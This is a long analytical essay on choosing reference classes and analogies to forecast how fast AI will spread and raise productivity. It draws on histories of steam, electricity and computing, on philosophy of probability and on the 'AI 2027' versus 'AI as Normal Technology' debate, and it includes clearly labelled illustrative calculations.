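People who pick examples from memory will mostly find technologies that lasted. Because they forget the ones that rose quickly and failed, they may conclude that every important change was slow and steady. Few would think of the *Great Eastern*, for example, if asked for a technology that advanced quickly. The first transatlantic cable is another fast failure. New Yorkers celebrated it in the streets in 1858, but it needed 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable worked for about a month and took eight years to replace.

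The economists' data have a similar gap. Comin and Mestieri took their 25 technologies from a dataset of 104, choosing major ones with records from both rich and poor countries, and they assume these represent everything invented in the period. A product that spread quickly through a few countries and then disappeared would not have qualified, which makes past adoption look slower than it was. The selection also leaves out inventions that never caught on, such as the passenger airship, which makes adoption look faster. Nobody knows which omission matters more. The second may matter less for AI, because AI has already spread widely.

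The other bias is that people credit a famous technology's inventor with everything the technology eventually did. Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin, which removed seeds from cotton, is reputed to have transformed the American South. AI Impacts estimates that it represented only 10 to 25 years of progress in the amount of cotton a person could clean in a day, and does not consider even that jump robust. Two obscure earlier gins may have been larger advances, though the records are poor. American cotton production was growing just as fast before Whitney's gin, and people kept using other methods for at least sixty years afterward. Penicillin did not produce a jump of even ten years' progress in reducing American syphilis deaths, partly because doctors already had an effective, if unpleasant, treatment.

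A technology's fame can make its adoption look faster or slower than it was. Someone who imagines that Eli Whitney's cotton gin changed the South at once is treating decades of gradual change as if they took one year. But fame can also make a transition look longer, because once a technology has become important, historians trace it back to its earliest crude ancestor and start counting from there.

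### Steam, horses and computers

In Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024), Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, starts counting from such an ancestor, the first practical steam engine, which Thomas Newcomen built in 1712 to pump water out of mines. An observer might have correctly predicted that engines would replace horses, but farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later. Newcomen's engine could only move back and forth, burned enormous amounts of coal and was the size of a small shed. Steam engines never became light enough for most farms, so practical tractors came only with the internal combustion engine. Railways even increased the demand for horses at first, because goods still had to get from the station to the farm.

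Crawford adds the electric motor as a second case and guesses that the transition to AI will take decades, though he thinks AI could eventually bring sustained economic growth of 10% a year or more. His explanation of the delay is convincing, particularly the point that early versions of a technology suit some uses long before others. His estimate of its length is weaker, because he chose his two main cases for their slowness and measures from the first crude machine to the disappearance of the old technology, which is about the longest interval he could have used. If today's AI is like Newcomen's engine, most of the delay is still to come, but if seventy years of research have already brought it to the stage of an early tractor, most of the delay may be over.

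An essay quoted in Conffab's *Horses* (2025) draws the opposite lesson from the same example. According to the essay, engines improved by about 20% a decade for two centuries, horses "didn't notice at all" for the first 120 years, and then 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Farm counts suggest a smaller fall, from about 19 million horses and mules in 1930 to under 8 million in 1950, and the decline had begun around 1920. Still, most of the replacement took about forty years out of more than two hundred. Steady progress can have little effect until a machine becomes better than what it replaces, and then have a rapid one. That is roughly what the forecasters expect from AI, though a forty-year replacement also fits the view that AI's effects will take decades.

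Nicholas Crafts compared steam with later technologies more systematically. He used growth accounting, which splits economic growth into the parts that come from more labour, more equipment and greater efficiency, to estimate how much each technology contributed. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003) dates steam's main boost to British productivity to about 80 years after James Watt's improved engine of 1769. The abstract of the published version (Crafts 2004) gives about 100 years. In 1830 steam engines made up only about 1.5% of Britain's capital, and many businesses still found water power cheaper. Steam became economical for most users only with the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century.

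Computing was much faster than steam. Information and communications technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam added to British growth in any period Crafts examined. Solow made his remark about computers and the productivity statistics during this period. Crafts (2001) argues in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* that the real puzzle is why economists had expected more so soon. Computing's contribution roughly doubled in the late 1990s.

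Electricity falls between steam and computing, since its main boost to growth took about half as long to arrive as steam's. Before the 1920s, it added about half as much to American growth each year as computing did before the mid-1990s. In the 1920s, it added more than computing did at any time before 1995.

Statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, which they could not do for steam engines, and Crafts estimates that this adds a little under 0.2 points to computing's yearly figure. The comparison also depends on the starting dates. Crafts's figures for computing begin in 1974, about thirty years after the first electronic computers, and his 80 years for steam would be closer to 140 if he had counted from Newcomen. But the difference in speed would remain large after reasonable adjustments, and it is evidence against treating the electric motor as the standard case.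 The IMF's article on industrial revolutions, which relies on Crafts, calls computing's gains unprecedented in speed and size and predicts that AI's will come faster than those of earlier general-purpose technologies.

A boom that starts quickly may not last. The economist Paul Krugman says the computing boom of the 1990s and 2000s faded disappointingly early, after perhaps ten years. He also points out that the great productivity boom after the Second World War did not depend on radical new technologies, so famous inventions are an incomplete guide to when economies grow quickly.

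### Where generative AI falls

Measured by first use, generative AI is at the fast end of these collections, with more than 40% of American adults using it within two years of ChatGPT's release. Fink and colleagues give no estimate for it, but their trend lines allow a rough comparison. For advanced economies, the line through all their technologies implies a lag of about 26 years for something invented in 1882 and about 10 years for something invented in 2022. The line through only those invented after 1990 implies about one year for 2022, although it rests on 12 observations, all of mobile networks. Generative AI's lag was much shorter than the first line implies and close to what the second implies. Its arrival was very fast, but about as fast as one would expect for a digital product that runs on devices people already own.

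There is no good evidence that AI's intensity of use lies outside the historical range. The figures on intensity compare countries with one another, so it is unclear how AI's 6% share of American work hours compares with them. The nearest comparison is the finding that generative AI spread through American workplaces about as fast as personal computers had.

AI may turn out to be unusual in how early it raises productivity. The time savings that American workers report would amount to about half a percentage point of productivity growth a year since ChatGPT's release. That is close to computing's contribution between 1974 and 1990 without the quality adjustment, and it has come in AI's first few years on the market. Steam added very little in its first sixty years. However, Crafts calculated computing's contribution from spending and output, while the AI figure comes from asking people how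 much time they saved. If national statistics confirm the AI figure, AI's first measurable gains will have come much sooner than those from steam or electricity, and Narayanan and Kapoor's "decades" will have to refer to the larger gains that come from reorganising work.

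## How to choose a reference class for AI

A dataset of past technologies can show how long a typical one took to spread, but we can use that figure to forecast AI's spread only if AI belongs in the dataset. Philosophers and psychologists who study forecasting have long worked on how to decide where a new case belongs, and most of that work is not about AI.

### One event, many classes

In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the logician John Venn imagines that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis, so he belongs to both classes. Both statistics can be true, yet they support opposite advice about whether he should go.

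In the 1940s the philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For John Smith, that would be English people with consumption who have moved to Madeira. If nobody has counted them, philosophers who follow Reichenbach usually hold that no conclusion is possible. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem* argues that one can often still draw a reasonable and informative conclusion from the two broader classes.

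AI belongs to more than one reference class. It is a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose large gains took decades, but it is also a digital product that runs on devices people already own, and such products have spread in a few years. Few technologies besides business computing and the internet belong to both classes. The members of a narrower class are more like AI, but there are fewer of them, and the narrowest class contains only AI, whose history is unfinished.

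Besides technologies and species, AI can be compared to social institutions. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, published in Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell compares large language models to markets and bureaucracies, which also turn the scattered knowledge of millions of people into simplified forms that others can use. He thinks powerful technologies take so long to put into use because they require deep social changes, and people fight over who should benefit. Someone who puts AI in this class will ask who gains power from it, but will have no obvious way to tell when productivity will rise.

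Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem also affects people who don't define probability as frequency. Someone who treats probability as the strength of the evidence must still choose which evidence to use. A theory that accepts any consistent set of beliefs avoids the problem, but only by giving no guidance. Hájek suggests treating probabilities as conditional from the start. For John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, the chance that living in Madeira will help him is at most 10% given only that he is English, and 90% given only that he has consumption. These two statements do not conflict, but he still has to decide which one to act on.

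### The outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a high-school course about judgment and decision-making. He asked the members how long they would need to finish, and their answers ranged from about a year and a half to two and a half years. Then he asked one of them, the curriculum expert Seymour Fox, how similar teams had done. Fox had just given an estimate as optimistic as everyone else's, but he recalled that about 40% of those teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average, and it ended up taking eight years.

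In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argue that people tend to treat their problem as unique and to forecast from their plans and from scenarios of how things will go. They call this the inside view. The outside view ignores those details and uses the results of similar past cases. Kahneman and Lovallo think the outside view usually gives more realistic forecasts, because people who plan a project rarely imagine all the ways it could be delayed.

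*AI 2027* is a scenario and looks like an inside view, which is some reason to expect its dates to be too early. AI companies' target dates should probably be moved back further, because the companies are forecasting their own work, as the textbook team was. But the comparison is limited, because Fox could remember teams that had attempted the same task, and there are no earlier projects that automated AI research. Moving the dates in *AI 2027* back would also have been a mistake so far, at least by the forecasters' own November 2026 estimate, which put AI research about five months ahead of the scenario.

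In his account of the textbook project for McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman called the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and wrote that the outside view indicates the right ballpark "if the reference class is properly chosen". In a 2003 article, he and Lovallo had listed choosing the class as the first of five steps in a forecast. Collins, in *The outside view*, quotes their remark that this step "involves both art and science".

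Collins also describes an experiment in which people saw a treatment's success rate together with one patient's story. When the story was bad, only 39% chose a treatment that worked 90% of the time. When it was good, 78% chose one that worked only 30% of the time. A vivid precedent can sway a forecast in the same way. The factory owner with his line shafts and Cortés with his 500 men are single stories, and readers may remember them after forgetting the average adoption lag.

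In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, complained that forecasters had stretched the term "outside view" too far. People were using it for extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting ideas that sound like science fiction, among other methods. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. The evidence for the outside view comes from reference classes, so using the same name for other methods gave them credibility that the evidence didn't support. He recommended dropping the term and naming the method instead.

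Kokotajlo describes an analogy as being like a reference class "but with lower standards", because it can rest on fewer cases and looser similarities. By this definition, nearly all the precedents in the dispute are analogies, including his own example of the conquistadors. The datasets on technology adoption come closest to a reference class. To show how people should talk about analogies, he gives sample sentences, including one in which the speaker is torn between seeing AI as a technology and seeing it as a new intelligent species.

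One reviewer of the post disagreed that the term "outside view" was useless, and kept using it for reasoning from patterns and "inside view" for reasoning from mechanisms. But the reviewer admitted that calling Robin Hanson's sequence of growth modes an outside view had made it sound stronger than it was.

### Testing one analogy

If most of the precedents are analogies, we need a way to judge them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains why counting similarities does not work. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid listed features that other planets share with Earth, such as orbiting the sun and turning on an axis, and concluded that they might well be inhabited. His list was accurate, but he did not know which of those features, if any, were relevant to life.

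In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three requirements for a good scientific analogy:

- The two cases share observable features.
- In the known case, those features have a causal connection with the further property that one wants to infer.
- Nobody has shown that the new case lacks something essential to that connection.

Physicists once modelled the flow of heat on the flow of a fluid. According to Hesse, the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

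Hesse's requirements are somewhat too strict. Benjamin Franklin predicted that metal points would attract lightning because lightning shared twelve properties with the electricity in his laboratory. He knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction to points, but he still had good grounds to test the prediction. Hesse also judged which differences were essential without asking what the analogy was for.

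Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, reduces the test to two conditions. First, someone who offers an analogy must state how the shared features are connected to the inferred property in the known case. Bartha calls this connection the prior association. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no known difference that would break it. Such a difference is a "critical disanalogy", and other differences don't count against the analogy.

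One claim is that AI will take decades to raise productivity because electricity did. It easily meets Hesse's first requirement, since both technologies have uses in almost every industry and early users fitted both into existing ways of working. For the causal connection, a supporter can say that factory owners gained little from motors until they reorganised their factories. The evidence for this is good, but the need to reorganise explains only why there was a delay. Much of its forty-year length came from old machinery that still worked and from the lack of a power grid.

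AI software largely lacks those causes, so the "decades" conclusion fails Bartha's second condition for software. It comes closer to meeting that condition for robots, which face similar obstacles. The more modest claim that AI's large gains will come only after firms reorganise meets both conditions. This fits one of the encyclopedia's rules of thumb, that an analogy is more plausible when its conclusion is weaker.

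In the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Scott Alexander suggests that AI is so general, and in some ways so similar to people, that fitting it into existing work is almost trivial. A lawyer can consult it like a paralegal, and a politician like a member of staff. If this set AI apart from earlier technologies, it would threaten even the modest claim. But early electric motors were also easy to fit into existing work, and factories that merely connected them to old shafts gained little. The ease of installing AI is therefore something it shares with electric motors, which is discouraging for anyone who expects large gains soon.

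AI would differ critically from electricity if it made reorganisation unnecessary or carried it out itself. If an AI could take over a whole job, including the meetings and the unusual cases, an employer could hire it as easily as a new person. No electric motor could do that, and today's chatbots cannot for most jobs. Strong AGI could by definition, so the analogy with electricity could hold for today's AI but fail for later AI.

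The analogy between AI and the rise of humans does not clearly meet Bartha's first condition. Researchers disagree about whether larger brains or accumulated culture made humans powerful, so it is unclear which feature of humans AI would need to share. An analogy can still be a good reason to take a possibility seriously, even if it provides no estimate of how likely that possibility is. Darwin wrote that the breeding of domestic animals made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", but he used the comparison to argue that the idea deserved investigation.

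### A class for diffusion but not for extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have contradicted themselves about reference classes. Less than a year before their long essay, they argued in their newsletter article *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They described three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. A forecaster can count similar past events, as car insurers do, or deduce the probability from a reliable model, as astronomers partly do for asteroids. Without either, the forecaster can only ask people to trust their judgment.

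In "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject inductive, deductive and subjective estimates of the probability that AI will cause extinction. They reject inductive estimates because "there is no reference class, as it is an event like no other". They consider several candidates, including animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, and conclude that none reveals anything about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Yet in their later essay, "AI as Normal Technology", they compare AI to electricity and use the Industrial Revolution to argue about what anyone can foresee.

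Alexander objects that "AI as Normal Technology" dismisses estimates of AI risk. It treats nuclear war as less speculative, he writes, but forecasters disagree widely about that too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. A sensible forecaster could start from one nuclear conflict in eighty years, but would abandon that rate if Vladimir Putin announced a nuclear war on live television and pressed the button.

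He is right that the two risks differ in degree. Narayanan and Kapoor say nearly the same about reference classes in general. They admit that no event has a single correct class, and they quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on the many classes that would fit a Greek exit from the euro, from failed negotiations to forced currency conversions. But they argue that human extinction is much further from anything on record.

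The apparent contradiction mostly disappears because the two claims concern different outcomes. Thousands of technologies have spread through economies and none has ended humanity, so there can be a reference class for AI's diffusion but none for extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that past breakthroughs can offer "qualitative insights", and the need to reorganise factories is one.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the best reply to the charge of selective analogies. It says the core of the thesis is a causal account, which doesn't depend on what share of past technologies spread slowly. Another example of a technology that spread fast doesn't refute this account unless it also shows that the limits outside the technology were missing or easy to overcome.

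But a causal account without a frequency gives no length for the delay, and it also changes who has the burden of proof. The guide calls the framework a "historically grounded default" with which readers can compare more exceptional claims about AI. If history makes the framework the default, it rests on a reference class, and readers can fairly ask who chose the cases. If it rests only on a mechanism, it is an inside view in the reviewer's sense, and Kahneman's evidence no longer favours it. The forecasters also have a mechanism, so neither account would start with an advantage.

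The history of how earlier technologies diffused is a guide to AI only while AI resembles those technologies. The question of whether somebody will soon build an AI unlike those technologies is close to the one for which Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no reference class. Their precedents therefore cannot show how likely they are to apply to AI.

### Growthers and base-raters

Alexander's main example of a misplaced base rate is COVID-19. He takes it from Tyler Cowen's column of 3 March 2020, which described "growthers", who extrapolated the curve of infections, and "base-raters", who accepted that the curve was exponential but thought very bad outcomes were unlikely, even if they could not say exactly why. In the base-raters' experience, the world rarely changed fast and growth rates did not stay the same for long. Cowen took them seriously, citing Tetlock's finding that base-rate thinking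 is often more reliable than expert opinion, and he ended undecided but increasingly worried.

The United States had roughly a hundred confirmed cases that day and nearly 200,000 by the end of the month. That is about eleven doublings in four weeks, although some of the increase came from wider testing. Alexander sees the same mistake in people who set aside AI risk as too speculative. He argues that the conditions for a pandemic were already visible by early March. The virus was dangerous, it had spread too far to contain, and trade and travel connected the world.

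Base rates did not have to mislead anyone, however. Someone who grouped COVID-19 with recent scares such as SARS, which ended in 2003 after about 8,000 known cases, would have expected it to fade. But the virus was already spreading from person to person on several continents, and the class of viruses that had done so included the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, which gave ample reason to worry. The base-raters ran into John Smith's problem again, since the virus belonged to both classes and they relied on the wrong one.

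Alexander asked himself whether it was fair to pick COVID-19 over false alarms such as Halley's Comet, and answered that great uncertainty is not proof of safety. This holds up as advice about precautions even if most alarms are false, because an unnecessary precaution may do far less harm than failing to prepare for a pandemic. Forecasts of how fast AI will transform the economy have no such asymmetry, since predicting five years when it takes thirty is as large an error as the reverse.

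Another epidemic is a better test of growthers than the comet. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have up to 1.4 million cases of Ebola by the following January if nothing changed. Aid arrived, people changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead, and the spread slowed. The whole West African epidemic ended with about 28,600 known cases. Communities could interrupt Ebola because it spreads mainly from people who are visibly ill or have died, whereas COVID-19 often spread from people who felt well.

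Extrapolating the growth in cases would have given the right forecast for COVID-19 in early 2020, but it gave a badly wrong one for Ebola in 2014. A forecaster could have told the two outbreaks apart only by asking what might stop the growth. The two camps already disagree about what might stop growth in AI, so neither outbreak favours one side.

### What both sides agree on

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the two groups' joint statement of November 2025, grew out of a workshop that July. Several of the participants spent two days there looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

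Both sides agree that AI is a normal technology before strong AGI, which the statement describes as something like "humans in the cloud". Until then, people whose tasks AI takes over will probably be able to switch to other tasks. Automating one part of AI research will speed up the whole only modestly, because another part will hold it back. Industries will hand work over to AI gradually, as they come to trust it and build what they need to use it.

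Narayanan and Kapoor also agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, things will not be normal at all, and they accept that their view will then have failed or stopped being useful. By definition, such AI would learn new tasks at least as well as top humans, so people could not stay employed simply by moving to work that AI has not reached.

The forecasters add in a footnote that the change may be gradual. If AI matches top humans at many jobs long before it does so at nearly all of them, it might stop being a normal technology somewhat before the first strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think anyone can create strong AGI just by scaling up models in a laboratory, because building it would require a feedback loop with the real world, which limits the pace. If strong AGI does arrive gradually in this way, they think their framework could remain helpful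 along the way.

The agreement makes the choice of reference class conditional, much as Hájek recommends for probabilities in general. Both sides would group AI with electricity and the internet if there is no strong AGI, but neither would if strong AGI arrives within a decade. So most of the disagreement about whether AI is more like a dynamo or a new species is about whether, and when, strong AGI will arrive.

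The two sides still disagree widely on that question. In the statement, the forecasters say strong AGI is more likely than not within a decade. Kokotajlo's median was then 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, each two to four years later than his median when *AI 2027* came out. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. In November 2025 both sides also expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later the forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that something close to it would arrive before 2028, so the two sides now agree much less on that point.

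### Putting numbers on the choice

One way to handle competing reference classes is to use several and average the results. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff 2023) does this for the risk from superhuman AI. Freitas-Groff collected base rates from several classes, including the effects of humans on other species, earlier inventions, the power of governments and corporations over individuals, and known extinction risks such as asteroids. He weighted them by how relevant and credible he found each. His estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the base rates.

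The choice of class accounts for much of that range. His weighted average was 6.7% for the class of species that faced a newly intelligent rival, but about 0.005% for known extinction risks, over a thousand times lower. The figure for the species class also drops to 0.5% if the ordinary average is replaced with the geometric mean, which multiplies the values together and takes a root, so very small values pull it down much more than they pull down an ordinary average.

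The class of earlier inventions shows how little data can lie behind such a figure. No invention has yet caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff began with a standard statistical assumption for cases with little evidence. If *n* threatening inventions have all proved survivable, it gives the next one this chance of causing extinction:

0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1)

Someone who counts 9 threatening inventions in history gets a 5% risk of extinction, and someone who counts 99 gets 0.5%. Both use the same record of extinctions, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from what each counts as a threatening invention.

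Critics call this exercise "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep proposing a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. Kokotajlo raises a harder objection in his post, criticising forecasters who average several methods with weights chosen by intuition. He says neither Tetlock's advice nor the forecasting tournaments support this practice.

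An example shows how the joint statement can improve on such an average. The outcome is that American output per hour worked grows by an average of at least 3% a year from 2027 to 2036. The United States has seldom kept up that rate for ten years. All the numbers below are invented.

| Class | Illustrative base rate | Illustrative weight |
|---|---|---|
| Early general-purpose technologies, such as steam and electricity | 5% | 60% |
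| Recent digital technologies | 20% | 30% |
| Arrivals of a far more capable kind of mind | 80% | 10% |

The combined forecast is 17%:

0.6 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 3% + 6% + 8% = 17%

Swapping the weights of the two technology classes, so that recent digital technologies count for 60%, raises the forecast from 17% to only 21.5%. Moving 20 points of weight from the early technologies to the new kind of mind raises it from 17% to 32%. With these numbers, whether electricity or the smartphone is the better precedent affects the forecast much less than whether AI is a technology of the usual kind.

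The weights also mean different things. AI is both a general-purpose technology and a digital one, so the first two express how relevant each class seems, and no future event will prove them right or wrong. The joint statement gives the third a clearer meaning. It can stand for the chance, *p*, that companies develop and deploy strong AGI early enough to affect the decade's growth. The forecast then becomes:

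(1 − *p*) × (forecast without strong AGI) + *p* × (forecast with strong AGI)

Without strong AGI, the two technology classes together give 10% if the early technologies get twice the weight of the digital ones, and 15% if the weights are reversed.

| Chance of strong AGI in time | Forecast if early technologies count more | Forecast if digital technologies count more |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 21.5% |
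| 30% | 31% | 34.5% |
| 50% | 45% | 47.5% |
| 70% | 59% | 60.5% |

As the chance of strong AGI rises, the choice between slow and fast technologies matters less. When that chance is 70%, the choice changes the forecast by only 1.5 percentage points. Estimating the chance of strong AGI is also useful because people can revise the estimate as evidence about AI research comes in, while that evidence doesn't help them judge how relevant steam engines are.

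Narayanan and Kapoor would probably decline to give a value for *p*. They call subjective probabilities about extinction "feelings dressed up as numbers". But their median estimate of decades implies that they think strong AGI within ten years is less likely than not. The forecasters think it is more likely than not, so the two camps are on opposite sides of the 50% row.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that *p* also depends on the obstacles that slow adoption. If AI has to learn from real use, slow adoption delays strong AGI, so anyone who becomes more confident in the precedents for slow adoption should lower *p*. The forecasters reject that link, so for them slow adoption is almost no evidence about *p*.

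The 80% in the third class is the least secure number in the calculation. Someone could agree that a world with strong AGI would not be normal and still doubt that measured productivity would grow fast. Governments might restrict the use of such AI, a catastrophe might shrink the economy, or physical industries might have to wait for robots. With a 50% chance of strong AGI, lowering the 80% to 40% would reduce the forecast from 45% to 25%. No economy has ever contained strong AGI, so we have no record we could use to correct the estimate.
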